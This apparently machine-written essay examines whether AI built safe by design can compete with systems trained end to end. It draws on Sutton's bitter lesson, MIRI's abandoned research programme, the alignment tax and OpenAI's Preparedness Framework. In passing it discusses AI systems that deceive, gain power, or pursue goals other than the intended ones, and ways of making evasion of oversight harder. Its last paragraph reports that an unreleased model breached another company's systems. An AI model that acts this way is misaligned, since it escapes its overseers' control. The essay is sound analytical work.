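# The bitter lesson and whether AI systems designed for safety can compete

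## The bitter lesson and what safety by design means

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that use growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods that build in what people know about a task. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward and penalty), named the claim in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Safety by design, an older idea from engineering, means making a system safe through the way people build it. The bitter lesson matters for safety by design because most AI designs intended to be safe depend on structure that people put in by hand, and on Sutton's account such structure tends to lose to general methods.

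A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Programmers don't write the network's behaviour by hand. Instead, a training procedure runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in single arithmetic steps called floating-point operations. For the largest systems it has grown about fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that the biggest training runs probably use more than 10^26 operations. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. With further training, it can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

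### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this as a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He writes that most researchers have worked as if the computation available to them were constant. On that assumption, it makes sense to rely on human knowledge, because little else will improve a program. But massively more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, and a different method may then perform best.

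At the frontier, larger budgets have added to the effect of cheaper chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation for one leading training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Methods that improve with more computation benefit whether it comes from lower prices or higher spending, but the source affects how long the growth can last. The report expects the fivefold annual increase to slow substantially if the investments fail to bring in revenue.

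Sutton sees a four-step pattern in the historical record. Researchers try to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back. The breakthrough finally comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation. The pattern can be drawn as two crossing curves on a graph of performance against computation. The knowledge-based method starts higher but flattens out, while the general method keeps climbing from a lower start. As computation gets cheaper, the field moves to the right along the graph and at some point passes the point where the curves cross.

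Sutton concedes that building in human knowledge and adding computation "need not run counter to each other", but he gives three reasons why in practice they do. Time that a researcher spends on one is time away from the other. People become attached to the approach they have invested in. And human knowledge tends to complicate a method, so that it takes less advantage of extra computation. The last reason matters most for designing safe systems, because it concerns the methods themselves and would hold even for a researcher with unlimited time and no attachments.

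According to Sutton, search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. A search program looks through possible courses of action and their consequences and picks the best it finds, so a faster machine lets it look further. A learning program adjusts itself to data or experience, so a faster machine lets it take in more examples or fit a larger network. Nobody has to redesign either program to use the faster machine.

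Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive, deep search on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had instead tried to give their programs a human understanding of the special structure of the game. Sutton recalls that the result dismayed them, and that they objected that "brute force" might have won this time but was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, but the programs that succeeded combined search with learning from games they played against themselves.

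In speech recognition, learning played the role that search played in chess. In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored a competition among speech recognition systems. Many entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. These models used less knowledge of speech and much more computation, and they won. Over the following decades, statistical methods came to dominate all of natural language processing. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, then relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation, along with very large training sets.

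Sutton's second, more philosophical lesson is that the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space, objects or other agents, are too complex to write down in a simple form. Researchers should therefore, he argues, build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself. He also notes that modern vision networks have discarded the hand-designed edge detectors and shape models of earlier decades but keep convolution (applying one small filter across the whole image) and certain invariances. People chose those features, and the networks that use them scale well. This example alone makes it hard to read the essay as a ban on all design. Critics dispute parts of Sutton's history.

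"The Bitter Lesson" measures success by capability, such as winning games and transcribing speech accurately, and does not discuss safety. The chess researchers built in knowledge to make their programs play better, so that knowledge had failed when the programs lost. A part added to prevent accidents may still prevent them even if the system performs less well than a competitor. Applying the bitter lesson to safety therefore requires the further claim that developers and their customers will choose the stronger system anyway.

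### Safety by design

In engineering, the simplest form of safety by design is to leave the hazard out. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with an airship. Filling it with a gas other than hydrogen removes the danger of fire, whereas keeping the hydrogen and adding equipment to prevent ignition only controls the danger. They call the first approach inherently safe design and list three other strategies: safety margins, mechanisms that fail safely (a fuse, or the dead man's switch on a train), and procedures such as audits and posted warnings.

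Applied to AI, the term has a strict and a loose use. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use it strictly, for approaches that aim at systems with principled safety guarantees. They observe that most such approaches either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard way of training them, because it is hard to prove anything about the safety of a large network. The loose use is more helpful here, and covers any attempt to make a system safe through how it is built, with or without a guarantee. Engineered safety structure means the parts and constraints that people build into a system so that they can understand, limit or prove what it does. Four kinds of this structure recur in the literature.

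One kind is the interpretable part, whose workings a person can read. In loan approval, which Varshney and Alemzadeh list among the uses of machine learning, a lender might use a points table in which income, debts and past defaults each add or subtract a fixed number, and approve every applicant above a certain total. A reviewer who notices that a line in the table reflects a coincidence in the old data can remove it before it does harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count explanations added to a complex model afterwards as inherently safe design, because such an explanation is not the rule the model actually uses to decide.

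*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that aim to prove a system safe using a formal world model. The designs have three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails. One of the paper's examples is translating software from the programming language C into Rust, a newer language that prevents many common memory errors. A language model writes the new program. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to contain no security flaws of certain named classes. The world model describes which inputs the program can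 receive and what an attacker can do. Nobody has to understand the language model for this to work, because the proof is about the program it wrote. However, the proof does not cover an attacker with a power that the world model omits.

A designer can also set fixed rules that hold whatever the learned parts of a system output. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a self-driving car with a "rulebook", a set of mathematically stated rules ranked by priority. For example, a rule against hitting a pedestrian would outrank a rule against crossing a lane marking. The car also has a smaller set of core rules, which a backup system upholds when the car is in a situation its designers didn't model. Onboard monitors check during the drive whether the designers' assumptions still hold, and hand control to the backup if they don't.

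The same car can illustrate a modular system, in which people divide the work among separate parts and decide what passes between them. One stage perceives the road, another predicts what other road users will do, a third plans a path and a fourth controls the steering and brakes. Each stage may contain a neural network, but engineers can still test the stages one at a time and inspect intermediate results, such as the list of objects that perception passes to prediction. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, extend the idea to general-purpose AI. They propose splitting a goal-directed system into subsystems with narrow tasks and no direct knowledge of one another. This would make it harder for the system to recognise and evade human oversight, and would let people monitor the messages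 between the parts. They also report that researchers have done little empirical work on whether such systems are easier to control.

Each of these designs requires someone to make something explicit, whether a readable rule, a model of the environment, a limit or a division of labour. Sutton's second lesson poses its greatest challenge to this requirement. Song and colleagues illustrate the difficulty when they discuss converting learned skills into verified code, using the example of a physicist who can usually program an algorithm she has discovered for steering a rocket, but not the procedure by which she recognises her mother.

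### Training for good behaviour and testing afterwards

The leading developers instead mostly use an approach close to end-to-end learning, in which a single training process shapes the whole path from input to output, with few hand-designed parts between. To build a present-day language model, a developer first trains it on an immense quantity of text and other data, then trains it further towards the behaviour the developer wants. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model receives reward for answers that the second scores highly. Developers typically alternate between such training and tests until the results satisfy them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Finished products often include engineered parts too, such as a filter that blocks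 harmful requests, but the model's own good behaviour comes from training.

Safety engineers ordinarily review a written specification and trace each requirement to the part that fulfils it. According to *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), a formal design specification is generally not feasible for a learned model, because the model takes its patterns from large training sets and its many variables make it a black box. The survey cites an analysis by Siebert and colleagues which found that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to machine-learning models.

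AI systems can still be tested, and tests catch many faults, but failing to find a fault does not show that there is none. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They also give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver having to step in. One may conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only as long as conditions stay the same. If other drivers grow used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the figure may no longer hold.

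These arguments come from researchers who favour formal guarantees, which are also limited. Song and colleagues, who also recommend work on such guarantees, state that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave. A developer today would be choosing between a working product with imperfect tests and a design whose main advantage, for general-purpose AI, is still a research goal. The design may also cost more or perform worse, which the literature calls the alignment tax or safety tax. Can AI systems whose safety rests on engineered structure match end-to-end learned systems closely enough, and for long enough, that developers will build the most powerful AI that way?

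## The early hope that general AI would be designed transparently

Some researchers who worried about superhuman AI in the 2000s hoped that safe designs would never have to compete with opaque ones. They were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can, and wanted its builders to understand from the start why each part worked. The best known of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 helped found the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he set out to describe the design features that would make an AI benevolent. He used "Friendly AI" to mean both this field of study and the system it was supposed to produce.

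### What understanding was supposed to buy

Yudkowsky (2006) made the case in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He began with the computer science result that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program does even something as simple as multiplication. Engineers still build chips that multiply reliably, because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can't say whether an arbitrary structure would carry 30-ton vehicles, but she can design one bridge that will. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe AI project needed to find one design whose good effects its builders could justify in advance, not to predict what AIs in general would do.

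If the builders designed a system's goal, they could predict the outcome of its actions even when they couldn't predict the actions themselves. Yudkowsky gives the example of a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport through an unfamiliar city. She can't guess the next turn, but she knows where the car will end up. A system more intelligent than its designers will often surprise them, but they could still hope to know its goal.

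The goal would also have to survive the system's changes to its own program. Yudkowsky borrowed an idea from chip design. To prove that a chip with 155 million transistors is correct, an engineer picks the intermediate steps, a theorem-proving program fills in the formal argument, and a simple checker confirms every line. A formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. An AI that could invent changes to itself and prove them correct might keep its original goal through many rewrites. He offered this as one possible route and didn't work it out in detail.

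Finally, legible reasoning would expose mistakes that tests miss. Yudkowsky told a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about a neural network the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly. But in the Pentagon's trials it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky feared that an AI could learn the wrong goal in the same way. A network trained to value human happiness using pictures of smiling faces might behave well while it was weak, but fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles once it became powerful.

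Bill Hibbard, whose proposal to train such values into machines had prompted the example, replied that the story gave a highly intelligent system an absurd failure of intelligence. He also doubted that a demand for proof was compatible with reinforcement learning, since its effective algorithms rely on random variation and unexpected ideas. His first point is weaker than it looks, because a system can understand what people meant and still pursue something else. His second point anticipated the whole programme's later trouble, because the methods that worked best were hard to prove anything about.

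Yudkowsky didn't require every component to be transparent. MIRI (2014) published an October 2013 conversation in which Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked whether a learned vision system could be part of a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" with that if the learning algorithm was well understood and the component only formed beliefs. He also didn't mind where a mathematical proof came from, as long as it was valid and its source couldn't break out and damage the rest of the system. He wanted the most rigour in the parts that chose actions, especially actions that modified the system itself. But he thought the safe architecture had to come first, and he was much more pessimistic about adding one to an existing powerful system.

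Jacob Steinhardt, another participant, disagreed. He thought that the more technical safety work was done, the later developers could add safety. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, compared the ground-up approach to autopilot software, which has a different architecture from a program meant only to solve problems cheaply. He also conceded that the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI therefore knew by 2013 that its preferred design would probably not be the fastest to build.

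MIRI's research agenda of the following year, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein), broke the project into theoretical problems. A highly reliable agent would need a realistic model of a world that contains the agent itself, a sound rule for making decisions, and a way to handle logical uncertainty (assigning probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or refuted). It would also need what the agenda called Vingean reflection, the ability to reason reliably about a more powerful successor without simulating it. The agenda also covered error tolerance and how to specify what the agent should value. MIRI's researchers wanted to be able to describe a good reasoner, even one that would need impossibly large computers, before anyone tried to build a practical version. They did not expect the answers to amount to a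 working program.

### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

Whether a careful group could build general AI before a less careful one with a faster method depended partly on what intelligence is made of. Yudkowsky argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, which was mainly about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world.

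Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood early that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and led a skilled team devoted to that idea. But the team didn't race ahead of others, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop of improvement was too weak. He thought human brains had taken over the world because each gain fed more strongly into the next, and that an AI that redesigned its own thinking would have a still tighter loop.

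The question was whether the design of minds is what Hanson called "lumpy", meaning that its quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. If it is, a small team that understands the crucial choices could build a transparent AGI before its rivals stumble on an opaque one. If it isn't, a small team has little chance of being first, and the finished system will contain too many separate improvements for anyone to understand them all.

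After another debate with Yudkowsky, held live in 2011, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to vast mental content and computing resources, and only slightly to new architecture. His view is close to the lesson Sutton published eight years later, and the part about computation has held up well. People still argue about the rest. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the language model GPT-4 as better than its predecessor in a hundred little ways, while others attribute most of the gain to more computation applied to a simple underlying idea. Under either account, the progress did not come from the kind of insight that would have made the system transparent.

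### Cyc and knowledge written by hand

The two men also disagreed about Cyc, the longest attempt to give a machine knowledge that people can read. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written programs that made discoveries by applying rules of thumb. They made progress at first but stalled as they used up their rules. Lenat decided that such programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated architecture. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat recounted that from 1984 he and his team built up a store of the general knowledge that people share and rely on. They entered it by hand as statements in formal logic. Once Cyc knew enough, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading and asking questions.

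Lenat (1995) reported that Cyc was approaching this transition and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. He also described a difficulty that Sutton would have recognised. Everyday truths hold only by default. For example, one can see other people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. The team therefore had to give each statement a context in which it was true and spell out the assumptions that defined that context.

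Cyc eventually held tens of millions of statements, after more than a thousand person-years of work. When Lenat died in 2023, it had still not reached the point where it would take over its own education. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, had already called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", and *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a profile of Lenat, repeated that verdict. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, points out that today's most advanced systems don't need to import anything from Cyc, and that Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011.

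Cyc is strong evidence against hand-written knowledge, since the project had decades, a consistent plan and a long head start on the language models that surpassed it. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's hope, because he dismissed nearly all of Cyc as "bogus" in 2008. He wanted people to understand the machinery an AI uses to acquire knowledge, and was content to let the AI acquire the knowledge itself. In one of his examples, programmers who want an AI to discover the orbits of the planets need to know the mathematics of inference but don't need to know Newton's physics.

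Deep learning has since shown that understanding the learning procedure isn't enough to make a system transparent. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, is short and well understood, but the billions of weights it produces are opaque. A transparent AGI would have needed a learning method whose results people could also read, which is roughly what MIRI looked for next.

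### How MIRI gave up the plan

Yudkowsky saw the danger of a rival method early. In the 2006 draft he argued that better hardware reduces the understanding a person needs to build an AI. His extreme case was natural selection, which produced human intelligence with enormous computation and no understanding. Faster computers would make AI easier to build, but he saw no reason why they would make it friendlier. He was much less alert to neural networks, the rival that won. In 2008 he remarked that they had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. In 2012 a deep network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players.

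MIRI began a new line of research in 2017. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described it as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the beginning to be transparent and alignable, in place of gradient descent. The researchers wanted to make parts of cognition legible without going back to the hand-written symbols of early AI. They wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell and used theory to reason about what the code would do. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, acknowledged that Paul Christiano, who hoped to align ordinary machine learning, was also working on the core problem. But MIRI thought that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align in practice.

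MIRI said it was not trying to beat machine learning on efficiency, speed of development or ease of use. Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. He compared one possible outcome to interval arithmetic, in which every operation returns lower and upper limits for the true answer. It doesn't make computers faster, and people use it only because they need to know how large the error could be. But the new foundations had to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, which is a severe requirement even for a slow method.

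By December 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares said the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue the work. MIRI continued its older theoretical research on agents, which this decision did not cover.

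OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released earlier in 2020, was changing expectations about what scaling alone could do. In a conversation with Ngo the next year, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view he associated with Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction. Yudkowsky still didn't believe that a much larger version of the same design would simply reach human level. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from the same period, he said he could see "no obvious winnable position".

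MIRI then shifted its main effort from research to policy and public communication, as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) explained. A reader who welcomed the change summarized the reasoning as a need to slow down capabilities work if alignment work can't be sped up. Yudkowsky and Soares took this position to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training without understanding the result, and that superhuman AI built by anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want governments to halt its development worldwide. They still object to opaque networks, but they no longer offer a transparent design that could be ready in time.

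### Too hard, or too late

Soares was unsure whether to blame the failure on MIRI's execution, the inherent difficulty of the domain or flaws in the underlying theory. He added that some of the hope was lost because the work seemed too slow, given how near AGI might be. So the participants cited both the difficulty of the problem and the prospect that a rival approach would reach AGI first. They did not claim that gradient descent had outperformed their foundations, and the two had never been tested against each other.

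Several years of work, with no demand for efficiency, produced nothing its own leaders wanted to keep building on, which is evidence that the problem is hard. Some critics think that no amount of time would have helped. They argue that sight and hearing deliver masses of numbers, and that a system weighing so much uncertain evidence will inevitably consist of huge tables of numbers. But the attempt was small. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million on all its activities in 2020, under 2% of the estimated cost of the computation for one leading training run today. Outsiders can't do much to settle whether the difficulty of the problem or the size of the attempt explains the result, because MIRI kept most of the technical work private.

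The two explanations have different implications for a new attempt. If the rival just arrived first, a new attempt needs more time, which could come from an international halt or from AI tools that speed up the mathematics. If the problem was too hard, more years of the same work would achieve little, and designers should aim for less than a fully understood mind. The guaranteed safe AI proposals of the 2020s do this by leaving the learned system opaque and requiring proofs only about what it produces, much as Yudkowsky had been willing to accept a proof from any source. Soares's other two possible explanations were poor execution and a mistaken theory. In either case, a different group with a better idea might still achieve the original goal.

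## The case that engineered safety structure will be outcompeted

MIRI's researchers did not try to make their new foundations as fast or as cheap as gradient descent. Other safety researchers think a safe method has to come close, because developers will otherwise use something else. Combined with Sutton's account of AI's history, their concern gives an argument against engineered safety structure in general:

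1. As computation grows, systems that learn with few built-in constraints gain more capability from it than systems with engineered safety structure.
2. Engineered safety structure limits what a system can learn or do, and designers can't remove the limits without giving up the safety.
3. Developers and users choose whichever system is more capable or cheaper.
4. No government, treaty or other authority stops them.

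The conclusion is that the most powerful AI systems will not be ones whose safety depends on engineered structure.

Sutton's examples support premise 1. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, illustrated premise 2 in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In his example, an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse whatever they don't understand. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

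Christiano also made much of the case for premises 3 and 4. He said in the interview that the problem exists because "you can't take it slow because other people aren't taking it slow". Even without competition, he thought the problem might still be a third as large, because most people want to be richer next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical. He had earlier considered an agreement to use only handicapped systems that people could control. Any party could gain by breaking it, and if the unrestricted systems were powerful enough, a few defectors might quickly overtake everyone else.

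### Whether the conclusion follows

The four premises show only that less constrained systems pull ahead eventually. A safe design might still be ahead when developers build the first very powerful systems, or so slightly behind that a cautious buyer doesn't care. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the gap becomes large enough to determine which systems people choose before the critical period ends. Sutton's history does little to support this premise, because his examples took decades and he was interested in which methods won in the end.

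The word "structure" is also too broad. Convolution is a kind of structure, and it scales well, so premise 1 is false of structure in general. For the argument to work, the premise must hold for every kind of structure that could make a powerful system safe, so a single safe design that kept pace would refute it.

Premise 3 depends on who suffers when a system goes wrong. A company that expected to suffer all the harm from a disaster would count that harm against the more dangerous system. It has much less reason to do so if most of the harm would fall on strangers, or if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. The premise is most plausible for risks that people disagree about, such as those from superhuman AI.

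Even if all five premises hold, powerful AI might still be safe, because the conclusion rules out only one way of making it safe. Training for good behaviour might still work. Each of the main replies in defence of engineered structure is an objection to a particular premise.

| Reply | What it denies |
| --- | --- |
| A gatekeeper checks the outputs of a learned system, which can go on growing behind it | Premise 1: the structure reduces the gain from computation |
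| A system that only predicts, or plans within fixed limits, can do most of what people need | Premise 2: the limits cost a lot of useful ability |
| Many narrow, supervised parts can together match one large system | Premise 2, for the same reason |
| Models that people can read perform almost as well as opaque ones | Premise 5: the gap becomes large enough to matter |
| Buyers will pay for evidence that a system is safe | Premise 3: capability and price decide the choice |
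| Law can forbid unsafe systems or make them expensive | Premise 4: no authority intervenes |
| A safe design needs to lead for only a few years | Premise 5: the gap opens in time |
| Safety work makes products better | Premise 2: safety costs capability |

### Christiano's requirement and the alignment tax

Christiano's demand that safe methods keep pace with unsafe ones grew out of a guess about how people would build AGI. In 2016 he used "prosaic" to describe AGI that developers could build by applying known learning methods with much more computation, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at only "more than 10%", but thought safety researchers should concentrate on it, partly because they could start working on existing methods immediately. Some people at MIRI considered prosaic AGI impossible to align. Christiano replied that nobody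 had strong evidence for that, and that if it were true, the world needed to know early because it would then have to rely on coordination.

If AGI is prosaic, anyone with enough money and chips can build an unsafe version with standard methods. A safe version then has to be nearly as good, or people have to agree not to build the unsafe one. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that nobody yet knew how to build AI that was both maximally effective and robustly beneficial, and that competition would by default push developers towards effectiveness. He thought either people could coordinate to resist that pressure or researchers could make enough technical progress to remove the trade-off.

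Researchers now usually discuss this trade-off as the alignment tax. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial and Dakara define it as the extra money, developers' time, computation or performance given up to make sure an AI system is aligned, relative to an unaligned alternative. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If aligning a system destroys all its performance, people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. In these terms, Christiano's two remedies are for companies and governments to be willing to bear the tax, or for researchers to reduce it, either by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align.

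For computation, the definition can be written as a formula. Suppose an ordinary system reaches some level of performance with an amount of computation C, and a safe system needs kC to reach the same level. Then k is the compute penalty and the tax is k − 1. If k stays constant while the computation available to developers grows fivefold a year, the safe system reaches each level later by

ln k / ln 5 years.

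A penalty of 1.2 delays the safe design by about six weeks, and a penalty of 10 by about 17 months. Premise 1 claims, in effect, that the penalty k rises as systems grow, so the delay keeps getting longer. In the worst case, the safe design reaches a limit that more computation can't overcome, and k becomes infinite. A constant penalty, even a large one, is a much smaller problem than a modest penalty that keeps growing, and telling them apart requires measurements at more than one scale.

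### Two kinds of competitiveness

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) judged each proposal on two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. He also judged each proposal's safety by asking whether the training objective is one we would want a system to pursue, and whether training really produces a system that pursues it. He left out any proposal that abandoned current machine learning, which excluded the kind of new foundation that MIRI, where he was then a researcher, was looking for.

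One of the eleven proposals, microscope AI, is a good test of both criteria. Developers train a network purely to predict data. They use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to confirm that it only predicts and isn't searching for ways to achieve a goal. Then they use the same tools to find out what the network has learned, and people act on that knowledge themselves, so the network never acts in the world.

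Hubinger thought the first half of the training process was probably competitive, since GPT-2, the best-known language model of the time, had shown that people could train strong predictors. He was unsure about the second half, extracting what the network knows. If that takes years, the team loses its lead. Whether the second half is competitive depends on how good the transparency tools are, which he did not try to estimate.

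Hubinger considered performance the bigger doubt about microscope AI. It can't control a robot's fingers or help with small decisions that are too numerous for people to make one by one. He thought it might still be enough if people mainly wanted AI for a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive or an AI researcher. Paying a person to make each of those decisions would cost comparatively little, and some customers might pay extra to deal with a human.

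AI research now looks like a worse fit for microscope AI than it did in 2020. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast episode, reports OpenAI's claim that its AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If the figure is roughly right, much of the value comes from a large volume of ordinary work, which a design without agents can't supply. The direction of research may still depend on a few human decisions, and microscope AI could keep a role there, but a company that used nothing else would give up most of this labour.

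Hubinger's next proposal, STEM AI, would restrict a system to science, engineering and mathematics so that it never models people, which should make it worse at deceiving them. Such a system could be extremely profitable, since solving problems in protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than anything a general assistant does. But Hubinger pointed out that it couldn't help align later AI systems with people, because its safety depends on never modeling them. A restricted design can therefore succeed commercially and still be useless for the task safety researchers care about most.

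*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* drew a harsher conclusion about proposals of this kind. Suppose the strongest AI systems contain what Hubinger and others call mesa-optimizers, learned parts that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one the developers intended. A safety scheme that excludes these parts will then fall behind, so a competitive scheme has to create them deliberately, while they are still misaligned, and then find a way to align them. The essay says an uncompetitive scheme could still be useful if activists and lobbyists stopped the alternatives, but that this would be hard too. Its author later moderated the claim, because the strongest AI might not behave like an agent. That possibility looks less likely now that companies hand so much work to agents.

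### Selection without anyone choosing danger

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, used evolutionary biology to reach a similar conclusion. He argued that natural selection can act on anything that varies, passes its traits on to later versions and spreads at a rate that depends on those traits. AI systems fit this description because developers build many of them, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that replace people, deceive them and gain power.

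His argument can replace premise 3 with the weaker claim that developers who pay for safety grow more slowly than those who don't. This doesn't require any developer to decide that safety isn't worth the money. A small disadvantage can have the same effect as a large one if it lasts. Suppose two kinds of system start with equal shares of the market, and use of the less constrained kind grows 10% faster in each round of competition. After 24 rounds, it is almost ten times as common as the other.

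Selection favours whatever the environment rewards, however, and people can change the environment. If accidents cause customers to leave or courts to award damages, safer systems may spread instead. Hendrycks recommended constraints on what AI systems can do and institutions that encourage cooperation, so he did not regard the outcome as fixed. The biological comparison is also weaker at the frontier, where a handful of companies each release a few major systems a year. In a population that small, one chief executive's decision can matter more than a slight average advantage.

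### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI has written this kind of pressure into its own rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability, such as one that can automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability must have them during development as well.

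OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced these rules, adds an exception. OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

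The conditions rule out a simple race to the bottom, but the condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks. Once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one may add little to the total danger, and a third even less. Each company could then sincerely claim to meet the condition and relax its rules, and the least careful developer would in effect set the safety standard for everyone. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to affect which safeguards it could maintain. It has less to do with engineered structure, because the safeguards in question, such as monitoring and security controls, mostly surround a model trained in the usual way. The clause also applies to commitments that OpenAI made voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on its duties under Californian and European law, and said that the Preparedness Framework includes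 practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the leading companies accepted some delays and extra computation. OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and another, Astra, approached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computation. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September,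 which it described as a competitive sacrifice, and that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

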